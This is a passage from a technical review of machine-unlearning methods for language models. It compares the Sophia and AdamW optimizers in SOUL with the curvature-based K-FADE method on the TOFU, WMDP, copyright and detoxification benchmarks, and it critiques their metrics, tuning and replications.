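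Jia and colleagues give one score per method and don't report error bars or the number of seeds. The PO difference is 33 of the 400 questions. If the questions were independent, its standard error would be about 3.3 points, so the choice of questions probably does not explain the difference. But that standard error leaves out variation between training runs, which could be large when the model is updated after every example. The differences on world facts are too small to interpret individually, because the percentages match a test of 117 questions, which makes each of Sophia's three leads there only two or three answers.

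ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces, shows a more consistent pattern. On the retain set, it was lower under Sophia than under AdamW for all three losses (0.596 against 0.612 for GradDiff, 0.814 against 0.905 for PO, 0.831 against 0.843 for NPO). On real authors and world facts, it was higher for all three. Sophia's runs kept distant knowledge slightly better but closely related knowledge slightly worse. This would be consistent with Sophia's large $\varepsilon$, which shortens the steps for weights with tiny gradients.

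One of the paper's privacy results, from a membership inference attack, is weaker than it looks. The attack tries to distinguish forget-set text from text outside the training data. An AUC of 1 means it always ranks the two correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The original model scored 0.789, GradDiff under AdamW 0.763 and GradDiff under Sophia 0.216. Jia and colleagues treat lower as better, but an attacker who reverses every guess turns 0.216 into 0.784, almost the same as before unlearning. For NPO, reversing the guesses gives 0.694 under AdamW and 0.773 under Sophia, so by this measure the Sophia model leaks more. The comparison texts are about real authors and world facts, while the forget set is about invented authors, so even a model retrained without the forget set might not score exactly 0.5.

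### Copyrighted text and toxic output

For the copyright task, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the Harry Potter books, then used 200 passages as the forget set and C4, a collection of web text, as the retain set. They tested each model by giving it the first 100 or 300 tokens of 300 excerpts and comparing its continuations with the books. The table shows the Llama-2-7B results with 300-token prompts. BLEU measures overlap with the original text, perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts Wikipedia text, and the last column is the average accuracy on eight general tests.

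| Loss and optimizer | BLEU | Perplexity | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.50 | 10.73 | 61.31% |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 0.63 | 11.18 | 60.06% |
| GradDiff, Sophia | 0.42 | 10.66 | 60.04% |
| PO, AdamW | 0.85 | 9.48 | 61.14% |
| PO, Sophia | 0.53 | 9.47 | 60.12% |
| NPO, AdamW | 0.40 | 10.17 | 61.37% |
| NPO, Sophia | 0.18 | 9.37 | 60.70% |

Here AdamW already removed 76% to 89% of the overlap, and Sophia removed 85% to 95%. The gain is consistent but much smaller than for GradDiff on TOFU. Jia and colleagues write that Sophia also improves perplexity and general accuracy. Both improved with all three losses on OPT-1.3B, but on Llama-2-7B general accuracy was lower with Sophia than with AdamW for all three, by 0.02 to 1.02 points.

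Perplexity is a poor measure of preserved ability in this experiment. Fine-tuning on Harry Potter had left OPT-1.3B with a perplexity of 59.33, and GradDiff lowered it to 37.25 under AdamW and 34.09 under Sophia. An unlearning method that only preserved the model's ability would leave perplexity near 59. The improvement most likely comes from the retain term, which trains the model on ordinary web text and repairs some of the damage from fine-tuning.

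The detoxification task used 200 harmful responses as the forget set. An automatic classifier assigned the toxicity scores, and lower is better. On Llama-2-7B, GradDiff barely changed toxicity with either optimizer. On prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the original model scored 0.1027, AdamW 0.0989 and Sophia 0.0987. On a second set of prompts, the Sophia model scored slightly higher than the original (0.0722 against 0.0710). PO reduced toxicity more, with PKU-SafeRLHF scores of 0.0790 under AdamW and 0.0443 under Sophia.

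The difference between Sophia and AdamW varied across the smaller models. GradDiff scored 0.0555 with Sophia and 0.1048 with AdamW on OPT-350M, but 0.0618 and 0.0673 on OPT-1.3B. Both OPT-1.3B runs also raised perplexity, from 16.49 to 28.77 with Sophia and to 30.87 with AdamW.

### Separate tuning for each optimizer

Jia and colleagues used a grid search to tune the learning rate and the retain weight $\lambda$ separately for each combination of loss, optimizer and task, so the two runs in a comparison often differ in more than the optimizer. For NPO on TOFU, AdamW used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $\lambda = 5$, while Sophia used $10^{-5}$ and $\lambda = 1$. For PO, each optimizer used the same learning rate as for NPO, but $\lambda$ was 1 with AdamW and 5 with Sophia. For GradDiff, $\lambda$ was 0.3 with AdamW and 2 with Sophia.

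Tuning each optimizer separately is the right design for a developer who wants to know which one gives the better model after a similar amount of work. AdamW and Sophia take steps of different lengths at the same learning rate, so using one rate for both would handicap one of them. A fair comparison also needs equal search budgets, wide enough search ranges, and settings chosen on data that do not enter the final scores. Jia and colleagues do not list the values they tried or the score they used to choose among them, and they describe no separate validation set.

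Sophia may also have been tuned more than AdamW. The paper describes Sophia's values for $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ as the most effective ones found, but elsewhere calls them defaults. For AdamW, it simply sets the two averaging constants to 0.9 and 0.999.

Separate tuning makes it much harder to say why Sophia did better. The retain weight $\lambda$ alone can't explain the extra forgetting on TOFU, because the Sophia runs with GradDiff and PO used a higher $\lambda$ and still forgot more. The higher $\lambda$ could explain why retention held up, since longer steps make a run forget faster and a higher $\lambda$ limits the damage to the model's performance on the retain set. AdamW might have reached a similar result with a higher learning rate and a higher $\lambda$, but readers can't tell whether the search included that combination.

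GradDiff's results under AdamW appear to vary widely. In the table above, the method barely forgets, with a ROUGE-L of 0.517 on the forget set and 0.612 on the retain set. When McKinney and colleagues ran TOFU's own GradDiff baseline on the same split, their selected model had lost nearly everything, scoring 0.07 on the forget set and 0.09 on the retain set. The 72.75% forget accuracy that makes Sophia's gain look so large is one point in this wide range. Plotting forget accuracy against retain accuracy over many learning rates would show whether AdamW comes close to Sophia's result at a setting between these two extremes.

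In four of the comparisons, the two optimizers have the same listed learning rate, $\lambda$ and number of epochs:

| Task, model and loss | Score (lower is better) | AdamW | Sophia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, Llama-2-7B, GradDiff | BLEU | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Copyright, Llama-2-7B, NPO | BLEU | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Detoxification, OPT-1.3B, PO | Toxicity on PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.0253 | 0.0165 |
| Detoxification, Llama-2-7B, GradDiff | Toxicity on PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.0989 | 0.0987 |

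Sophia is ahead in three and level in the fourth, and a difference in $\lambda$ can't be the reason. A difference in step length still could be, since clipped weights with noisy gradients move about 4.4 times as far per step under Sophia as under AdamW. Longer steps would also help explain why perplexity improved in the first three comparisons, since the retain term trains on web text and a run that moves further benefits more from that training.

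AdamW's learning rates on the Llama-2-7B copyright task count against this explanation. The chosen rate for PO was $5\times10^{-5}$, ten times the rate for GradDiff. If the search covered the same range for GradDiff, it included longer AdamW steps that were not selected. It would matter a great deal whether the model forgot too little in those runs or was damaged too much, but the paper does not report them.

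Jia and colleagues also plot accuracy after each epoch on TOFU. Forget accuracy falls faster under Sophia than under AdamW. They attribute this to SOUL accounting for the effect of the forget data, as influence unlearning does, and they credit the optimizer's adaptive learning rate with restoring retain accuracy. A larger step size would also make forgetting faster. Because training is limited to five epochs, the slower run stops further from the scores it would reach with more training, so part of the gap in final scores may come from the difference in speed.

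### Two definitions of forget quality

The SOUL and TOFU papers both report a score called forget quality, which they calculate with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on truth ratios. The test finds the largest gap $D$ between two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, which is small when a gap that large would be unlikely if the distributions were the same. But the papers compare different distributions, and a high p-value counts as better forgetting in one and worse in the other.

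Maini and colleagues define forget quality as the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned and retrained models on forget-set questions. Jia and colleagues instead compare the unlearned model's behavior on the forget set with its behavior on the retain set, and define forget quality as one minus the p-value. A high score on their measure therefore means that the model treats the two sets differently.

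Suppose there are 400 questions in each set and the distributions differ most at a truth ratio of 0.6. A low ratio means that the model favours the right answer. For two groups of 400, the p-value is approximately

$$p \approx 2e^{-400D^2}.$$

The next table uses invented figures for three models. The third responds to forget-set questions with strings of brackets.

| Model | Forget questions below 0.6 | Retain questions below 0.6 | Forget quality, SOUL | Forget quality, TOFU |
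|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% | 0.00 | $5\times10^{-16}$ |
| Retrained | 40% | 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broken output | 10% | 70% | 1.00 | $5\times10^{-16}$ |

For the broken model, the gap between forget and retain questions is 0.6, which makes the p-value practically zero and SOUL's score 1.00. Its gap from the retrained model is 0.3, so TOFU's score is $2e^{-36}$, or about $5\times10^{-16}$. The original model gets the same TOFU score because it still favours the right answers too often. TOFU's forget quality therefore can't distinguish a model that has forgotten too little from one that has forgotten too much, and readers need a second measure, such as ROUGE-L on the forget set.

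Neither test uses the text the model writes. The truth ratio uses only the probabilities of fixed right and wrong answers, and a model that prefers brackets still gives each of those answers a tiny probability. If ascent has reduced the right answer to 0.0001 per token and the wrong answers to 0.0002, the ratio is 2. That is as if the model firmly preferred the wrong answers, although it would never produce any of them.

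SOUL's definition gives a properly retrained model a perfect score. When Maini and colleagues compared forget and retain questions on a model trained only on the retain set, the p-value was $1.1\times10^{-19}$, which SOUL's definition converts to 1.00. But nearly any model that has forgotten the forget set gets the same score, including a badly damaged one.

Scores below about 0.95 on SOUL's version also mean very little. When two distributions are the same, the score, which is one minus the p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On TOFU, the original model scored 0.36, GradDiff under AdamW 0.02, PO under AdamW 0.72 and PO under Sophia 0.92, all below the usual threshold for a significant difference between the two sets. The rise from 0.72 to 0.92 is therefore not good evidence that Sophia improved PO, and the drop from 0.36 to 0.02 does not show that AdamW made the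 model worse than it started. Only GradDiff under Sophia and the two NPO runs, all at 1.00, pass the threshold.

### The 2026 retests of SOUL

In February 2026, McKinney and colleagues ran SOUL with GradDiff on the 10% split of TOFU and scored it by TOFU's definition. Forget quality was $5.56\times10^{-14}$ and model utility was 0.58, compared with 0.61 for a retrained model. They attribute the low forget quality to the change of definition, and the ROUGE scores support them:

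| ROUGE on | SOUL, by Jia and colleagues | SOUL, by McKinney and colleagues | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Retain set | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Real authors | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| World facts | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The retest reproduced the forgetting almost exactly, but the forgetting was far too strong. A retrained model still scores 0.41 on the forget set because it can write a plausible sentence that shares words with the right answer. The SOUL model scores 0.02, and in the sample outputs it responds with Cyrillic characters. Retention was clearly worse in the retest than in the original paper, except on world facts. Both groups used the published settings, so the drop from 0.60 to 0.45 could come from variation between runs, small differences in the code or different ways of calculating ROUGE. Any of these would be a reason to distrust gaps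 of a few points in single-run results.

SOUL's forget quality of $5.56\times10^{-14}$ means its outputs are easy to tell from a retrained model's, but the p-value exaggerates the size of the difference. If the test covered all 400 questions, the formula above gives a moderate gap $D$ of about 0.28. A gap of less than about 0.10 would have passed at the 5% level.

The same table contains TOFU's first-order GradDiff baseline, with a forget quality of $3.3\times10^{-4}$ and a utility of 0.07. SOUL has a lower forget quality but a much higher utility, so neither is better on both scores. McKinney and colleagues chose which models to show by the product of the two scores, which can favour a model with very low utility if its forget quality is many orders of magnitude higher. Their experiment was not designed to compare optimizers, and it does not show how well AdamW would have performed with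 SOUL's batch size and $\lambda$.

Their evidence on WMDP is more limited. A footnote reports, without figures, that in preliminary experiments a replication of SOUL lost significantly more MMLU accuracy than the other baselines at the same score on the biology questions. The two baselines in the main comparison lost 0.9 and 1.7 points, so SOUL presumably lost more than either.

McKinney and colleagues tested SOUL as a competitor to their own method, K-FADE, for which they tried a range of step sizes. For SOUL on TOFU, they used the default settings, which Jia and colleagues had chosen to do well on other measures. Settings that push forget accuracy as low as possible tend to push it below a retrained model's. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might score better on TOFU's definition, and a fair test would include a search for such settings. The retests are good evidence that SOUL's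 published settings do not approximate retraining, but only weak evidence of what Sophia could achieve if tuned for that goal.

### AdamW and Sophia over three seeds

The most useful recent comparison of AdamW and Sophia is in *Spectral Unlearning*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026). They used both as baselines for their own optimizers, which update each weight matrix as a whole, so they had no obvious reason to favour either baseline. They ran the experiments on TOFU for ten epochs, using Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and averaged the results over three seeds.

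The experiments cover RMU as well as GradDiff and NPO. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random direction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for memorization, privacy and utility, and a retrained model gets between 0.72 and 0.74 on this measure. Each table cell gives AdamW's score first and Sophia's second.

| Loss | 1B model, 10% split | 1B model, 5% split | 3B model, 10% split | 3B model, 5% split |
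|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.38, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.54, 0.66 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.61, 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.69, 0.56 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.72, 0.73 |

Choi and colleagues write that Sophia outperforms AdamW. Across the twelve cases, Sophia wins seven, ties one and loses four. The median difference is 0.015 in Sophia's favour, and eight of the twelve differences are 0.03 or less. Sophia's advantage is comparable in size to SOUL's GradDiff result in only one case, the 3-billion-parameter model with the 10% split.

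Sophia's three largest leads came in runs where AdamW reportedly forgot too little. In the GradDiff case, Choi and colleagues report that AdamW failed to forget, and its memorization score was 0.25 against Sophia's 0.57. In the other two, the NPO runs on the 5% split, they say AdamW did not reach the retrained model's loss in the time allowed. Sophia trailed AdamW by the most with RMU on the smaller model, where Sophia seems to have forgotten too much. Its memorization score rose to 0.84, well above the retrained model's 0.65, while its utility fell to 0.36.

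Longer steps would account for most of this pattern, since they help when AdamW stops too early and hurt when it has already gone far enough. They do not explain the two NPO runs on the 5% split, where AdamW also had lower utility than Sophia, because a run that changes the model less should normally preserve more utility. Choi and colleagues also used Hutchinson's estimator for Sophia's curvature, whereas SOUL used squared gradients, so their curvature estimate may have contributed something that SOUL's did not.

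## Using fuller curvature estimates in a few large steps

SOUL keeps one noisy curvature value per weight and takes about 2,000 small steps. K-FADE, by McKinney and colleagues, uses most of its computation to estimate curvature, including interactions between weights, and then takes between one and eight large steps. Taking so few steps makes it possible to change the curvature estimate and leave everything else the same, which McKinney and colleagues did on a small model. Their experiment comes closer to testing whether curvature explains the gains than the comparisons of Sophia with AdamW do.

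### The best step for a fixed change in retain outputs

K-FADE solves a constrained problem at each step. It raises a forget-set loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ as far as possible without changing the model's outputs on the retain set by more than a chosen amount, measured by KL divergence. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_F$ and $G$ the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retain set. For a small weight change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $g^\top\delta$. The KL divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and can't be negative, so it has no linear term, which leaves the $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ given earlier. The problem is then

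$$\max_\delta\; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta \le \tfrac12\alpha^2.$$

At the solution, the gradients of the two expressions point the same way, so $g = \mu G\delta$ for some positive number $\mu$. Solving for $\delta$ and choosing $\mu$ to use up the whole KL budget gives

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}}\; G^{-1} g,$$

which raises the forget-set loss by $\alpha\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1}g}$. The paper prints this direction with a minus sign, which would lower the loss, but its algorithm correctly adds the step.

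GradDiff also balances forgetting against retention, but it measures the effect on the retain set from a small batch at each step. K-FADE collects the same information from the whole retain sample before updating the model. In the WMDP experiments, that sample had at least 4,000 sequences of 512 tokens, or at least two million tokens.

### What a diagonal estimate misses

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are nearly the same on retain text. Each has a mean square of 1, and their average product is 0.9. If the output's own curvature is 1, the curvature matrix for the two weights is

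$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $g$ says that only the first weight affects the forget-set loss. A diagonal estimate keeps the two 1s and drops the 0.9s. It is then the identity matrix, and the step is ordinary gradient ascent. The full matrix gives a step in the direction $(1, -0.9)$. Lowering the second weight cancels most of what the first change does to retain outputs. The table compares the two steps at the same KL divergence, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

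| | Diagonal estimate | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | (0.100, 0) | (0.229, −0.206) |
| Retain-set KL | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Rise in forget-set loss | 0.100 | 0.229 |
| Distance moved | 0.100 | 0.309 |

The full matrix more than doubles the forgetting for the same disturbance. It also moves the weights three times as far, so the diagonal step would produce more forgetting if both methods were limited to the same distance. The gain from the full matrix depends on the gradient. If $g$ were $(1, 1)$, both estimates would give the same direction and there would be no gain.

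### Kronecker factors and the eigenvalue correction

No one can store the full $G$ for a language model. K-FAC approximates it one layer at a time and ignores interactions between layers. Consider a layer that computes $s = Wa$ from its inputs $a$. Sample a label from the model's own predictions and let $d$ be the derivative of that label's log-probability with respect to $s$. The derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is then $d_i a_j$, and the curvature linking two weights of the layer is

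$$\mathbb{E}[d_i d_k\, a_j a_l] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[d_i d_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l] = S_{ik} A_{jl}.$$

K-FAC treats inputs and output derivatives as independent, so it needs only two matrices per layer, $A$ for the inputs and $S$ for the output derivatives. If $\Gamma$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_F$ for the layer, the undamped direction is $S^{-1}\Gamma A^{-1}$. In the two-weight example, $A$ is the matrix above and $S$ is 1, so K-FAC captures the interaction exactly.

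A layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs has about 59 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have $3.4\times10^{15}$ entries, but $A$ and $S$ together have only 222 million, about four times the number of weights.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose an input $a$ is 1 on half the tokens and 3 on the rest, and the output derivative $d$ is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The true curvature is the average of $d^2a^2$, which is 0.5. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of $d^2$, which is 0.5, by the average of $a^2$, which is 5, and gets 2.5.

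EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. It computes the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, rotates the sampled-label gradients into those directions, and averages their squares in each one. These averages replace the products of eigenvalues that K-FAC uses. The correction takes another pass over the data and as much extra memory as the layer's weights. EK-FAC is still an approximation because it keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors.

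### Damping and the length of the step

Like Fisher Removal, K-FADE needs a damping constant $\kappa$. McKinney and colleagues used $10^{-14}$ on WMDP and $10^{-8}$ on TOFU, far below the value of 1 that Gu and colleagues chose.

The K-FADE paper doesn't report eigenvalues, but their average can be roughly estimated. On WMDP, K-FADE changed about 470 million weights. If the sampled-label gradients for those weights had length 1, the average eigenvalue would be about $2\times10^{-9}$, some 200,000 times the damping $\kappa$. On TOFU, it changed nearly 3 billion weights, and under the same assumption the damping would be about 30 times the average eigenvalue. Curvature could then shape the step only in directions where it is well above average. An implementer should compare $\kappa$ with the fitted eigenvalues, since it can be negligible in one run and dominant in another.

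Damping also shortens the step, so K-FADE rescales it. With $r = (G+\kappa I)^{-1}g$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{g^\top r}}\; r.$$

Under the quadratic approximation, this step produces a KL divergence of at most $\tfrac12\alpha^2$, and close to that when $\kappa$ is small. In the two-weight example, damping of 0.1 reduces the KL divergence by a factor of 3.5 for the unscaled step and 1.8 for the rescaled step. The rescaling therefore makes $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ easier to tune separately, but doesn't fully separate their effects when damping is heavy. The rescaling also controls step size, so K-FADE, like Sophia, combines step-size control with curvature.

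### The whole procedure

A run with several steps goes as follows.

1. Divide the forget set into as many equal parts as there will be steps.
2. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC to the current model on the retain set.
3. Average the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_F$ over the next part of the forget set.
4. Multiply it by the damped inverse, rescale the result and add it to the weights.
5. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

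K-FADE changes only the up and down projections, the matrices in each feed-forward layer that widen and narrow the activations. In Mistral-7B, these matrices contain 52% of the weights.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_F$ depends on the goal. To imitate retraining, McKinney and colleagues use the ordinary training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. To suppress hazardous knowledge over many steps, they had better results with the margin loss, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the derivative with respect to that token's logit is only −0.01 for the ordinary loss but −1 for the margin loss. The margin loss can therefore start lowering confident predictions at once. (A second formula for it in the paper, the ordinary loss raised to the power $1-p$, is a different function. At $p = 0.5$ it gives 0.83 instead of 0.)

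### Results on WMDP and TOFU

McKinney and colleagues tested EK-FAC on WMDP by taking eight steps on Zephyr-7B with the margin loss, four for biology and four for cybersecurity. They changed only layers 3 to 6, refitted the curvature estimate at each step, and ran everything on one H100 GPU. They compared the result with the published checkpoints of RMU and ELM. ELM steers the model toward harmless text and penalizes changes in its outputs on the retain data.

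| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods suppress the hazardous knowledge equally well, within the standard errors. K-FADE does better in the last column, the average KL divergence per token on answers to 30,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Its 95% interval, 0.024 to 0.035, lies entirely below RMU's, 0.044 to 0.061. McKinney and colleagues did not fit the curvature on these instructions, so K-FADE's advantage isn't simply the result of testing it on data it was optimized for.

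K-FADE's remaining damage is concentrated in a few topics. The model produces repeated word fragments when asked how a virus enters a cell, and it also fails on harmless questions about DNA and peptides. The ELM model changes nearly all its answers a little and loses some ability to explain simple programs.

On TOFU, one K-FAC step on Llama-2-7B did better than SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model.

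| Split and method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retain set | ROUGE, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, retrained | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 5%, SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5%, K-FADE | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 10%, retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 10%, SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 10%, K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The p-values again exaggerate the difference on the 10% split. If the test covered all 400 questions, the largest gap from the retrained model's distribution was about 0.04 for K-FADE and 0.11 for SimNPO. K-FADE's step size was also tuned, whereas SimNPO used its default settings. Some of K-FADE's answers are broken. Its reply to a question about one author's genre mostly repeats her first name, while SimNPO gives a fluent wrong answer.

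The retain scores also cast doubt on the quadratic approximation. At the largest step size in the search, 0.011, the predicted retain-set KL is at most 0.00006. A change that small should barely affect ROUGE, yet retain-set ROUGE on the 10% split is 0.52, against 0.98 for the retrained model. Either the real change was far larger than predicted or the code scales the curvature differently from the formulas. Measuring the KL divergence after each step is therefore safer than relying on $\alpha$.

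Neither benchmark isolates the effect of curvature, because K-FADE differs from RMU, ELM and SimNPO in its loss, its number of steps and the layers it changes, as well as in its preconditioner.

### The ablation on Phi-1.5

McKinney and colleagues ran their most informative experiment on Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using TOFU's 10% split. They took a single step and changed the curvature estimate:

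- the identity matrix, which makes the step plain gradient ascent
- a diagonal Gauss-Newton estimate
- K-FAC
- EK-FAC, fitted either on the retain set or on the retain and forget sets together.

For each estimate they tried a range of step sizes and plotted forget quality against the KL divergence on the retain set.

K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both did much better than the diagonal estimate. Steps using the diagonal estimate could eventually reach high forget quality, but only by changing outputs on the retain data much more and significantly reducing model utility.

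Step size can't explain this difference, because the sweep tries many lengths for each direction. A single step has only a direction and a length, so when one estimate gives better forgetting than another at the same measured KL, its direction is better. In the two-weight example, a longer diagonal step could also raise the forget-set loss by 0.229, but its retain-set KL would be 0.026, about five times that of the full-matrix step.

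SOUL's comparison doesn't control for step length, because Jia and colleagues reported one selected run for each optimizer, and the runs used steps of different lengths. The Phi-1.5 experiment uses the same data and number of steps for every curvature estimate, and tests each estimate over a range of step lengths.

The result also bears on diagonal methods such as SOUL. McKinney and colleagues describe their diagonal estimate as similar to SOUL's, but theirs should be better because it approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix from many examples, while SOUL appears to square the gradient of a combined forget and retain loss on one example at a time. If the better estimate misses most of the useful structure, SOUL's probably does too.

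It is less clear whether a diagonal estimate is better than none. McKinney and colleagues list the identity matrix, the control for this question, among the estimates they tested, but they don't discuss its result or report the numbers in a table. Their conclusion compares diagonal with Kronecker-factored curvature, which supports the claim that interactions between weights matter but doesn't show whether the diagonal part of the curvature contributed anything to SOUL.

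Damping is another complication, because it changes the direction of a step as well as its length. McKinney and colleagues used a damping constant of $10^{-8}$ for K-FAC and $10^{-10}$ for the others, and they mention that the estimates differ in how sensitive they are to it. They report no damping sweep for the diagonal estimate, so a bad setting could explain part of its poor result. The diagonal estimate would be vulnerable to a bad setting because it has many near-zero entries, and dividing by them gives a few weights enormous steps. Clipping would limit those steps, but the experiment didn't use it.

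The restriction to one step also favours the fuller estimates. A first-order method usually takes many steps and includes a retain gradient, which can repair damage from earlier steps. In the earlier example with a dataset of counts, gradient descent at a fixed rate got most of the way to the retrained value once it could recompute the gradient. K-FAC's advantage might similarly shrink over 100 steps. The experiment also covers only one small model and omits AdamW and momentum.

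Fitting the full EK-FAC estimate took about as long as fine-tuning the model again, which removes the practical reason for unlearning on this benchmark. K-FAC and a version of EK-FAC fitted on 900 examples were both faster and lost little quality. They took about as long as SimNPO's ten epochs or slightly less. An estimate can also be reused when $\alpha$ or $\kappa$ changes or a later removal request arrives.

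In separate timing tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, fitting time grew roughly in proportion to model size. However, the stage that computes eigenvectors took longer on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the 14-billion one. The time for this stage rises with the cube of a layer's width, and the smaller model has fewer but wider layers.

### Retain-set or full-data curvature

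McKinney and colleagues found that adding the forget set to the curvature estimate generally made unlearning less specific, meaning it disturbed other outputs more. They give no figures for this, but the derivation predicts it, because the constraint applies only to retain outputs and curvature from the forget set penalizes the changes that unlearning is supposed to make.

For example, suppose two weights have equal gradients on the forget-set loss, retain curvatures of 1 each, and forget curvatures of 9 and 1. If the step uses only retain curvature, both weights move equally far. Adding the forget curvature makes the first weight move a fifth as far as the second, and the step produces 17% less forgetting for the same retain-set KL.

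Retain curvature also affects methods whose optimizers never estimate it. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived how far GradDiff's solution lies from the retrained model in linear regression. On any inputs $X_a$, the difference in outputs is

$$\frac{\rho}{n}\, X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top \left(I - \frac{\rho}{n} X_f H_r^{-1} X_f^\top\right)^{-1} e_f.$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight on the forget term, $n$ is the number of training examples, $X_f$ holds the forget inputs, $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain objective and $e_f$ is the retrained model's error on the forget set. The matrix $X_f H_r^{-1}X_f^\top$ is large when the forget examples are unlike the retain data. The matrix $X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top$, where $X_a$ holds the retain inputs, measures how much forgetting affects the model's predictions on the retain inputs.

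In the earlier least-squares example, with nine points at 10 and one at 20, retraining without the outlier gives 10, while GradDiff with equal weight on every example ($\rho = 1$) has its minimum at 8.75. AdamW, Sophia and Newton's method would all reach 8.75 if they ran to convergence, because a preconditioner changes the path to the minimum but not its location. In a problem like this, a better optimizer can bring GradDiff closer to retraining only if the run stops early. Language-model runs stop early, and their losses have many stationary points, so the optimizer can still affect the outcome.

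Zhao and colleagues tested a local version of the formula on small image classifiers. They compared predictions based on retain curvature with predictions that treat all directions alike. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes in retain outputs under GradDiff.

| Dataset and forget set | With retain curvature | Without curvature |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random images | 0.72 | 0.40 |
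| MNIST, one class | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Curvature clearly helps here, but only for tiny changes. These runs all started at the retrained model and ended within 0.005 of it in weight space. When Zhao and colleagues instead started one MNIST seed from the original model, as in real unlearning, GradDiff reached a different stationary point and the correlation on forget-set outputs fell to about zero.

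The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. It used a mostly diagonal curvature estimate for a set of LoRA weights to predict which retain examples unlearning would disturb most. The rank correlations were between 0.26 and 0.49, well above chance, but simpler predictors, such as an example's loss or the size of its gradient, did about as well or better. Like the Phi-1.5 ablation, this suggests that diagonal curvature adds little, although the restriction to LoRA weights may have contributed to the result.

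Zhao and colleagues report one result that seems to count against large Newton steps, but the setup strongly favoured GradDiff. On MNIST with random images removed, the forget-set outputs after a Newton step differed from the retrained model's by 0.455 on average, compared with 0.010 for GradDiff. The retrained model came from 500 Adam steps on the retain objective, starting from the original weights. GradDiff used the same optimizer, starting point, learning rate and number of steps, and its forget term had an average weight of only 0.001, so it was almost the same run. The Newton step was at a disadvantage because it is meant to reach a minimum, and nothing guaranteed that the retrained model was at one.

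### Getting the effect from retain gradients

In *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) derived a similar update from a different objective. They looked for the step that brings the model closest to the retrained one while limiting the KL divergence on retain data. In the resulting update, the inverse retain Hessian again multiplies the forget gradient. Their derivation assumes that the retain gradient stays near zero throughout.

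They worked on image models and did not compute the Hessian. Their method takes one forgetting step, fine-tunes on the retain set for several steps, and then moves the original weights part of the way toward the fine-tuned weights. The fine-tuning undoes changes that matter for retain outputs and leaves most other changes in place.

The two-weight example shows how this works. Its curvature is 1.9 in the direction $(1, 1)$ and 0.1 in the direction $(1, -1)$. Starting at a retain minimum, we take the gradient-ascent step $(0.1, 0)$, then five gradient steps on the retain loss with a learning rate of 0.5. These five steps remove almost all of the change along $(1, 1)$ but leave 77% of the change along $(1, -1)$, so the remaining change is about $(0.039, -0.039)$. This is close to the full-matrix direction, $(1, -0.9)$, and required only gradients. After 100 fine-tuning steps instead of five,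 however, less than 1% of the change would remain.

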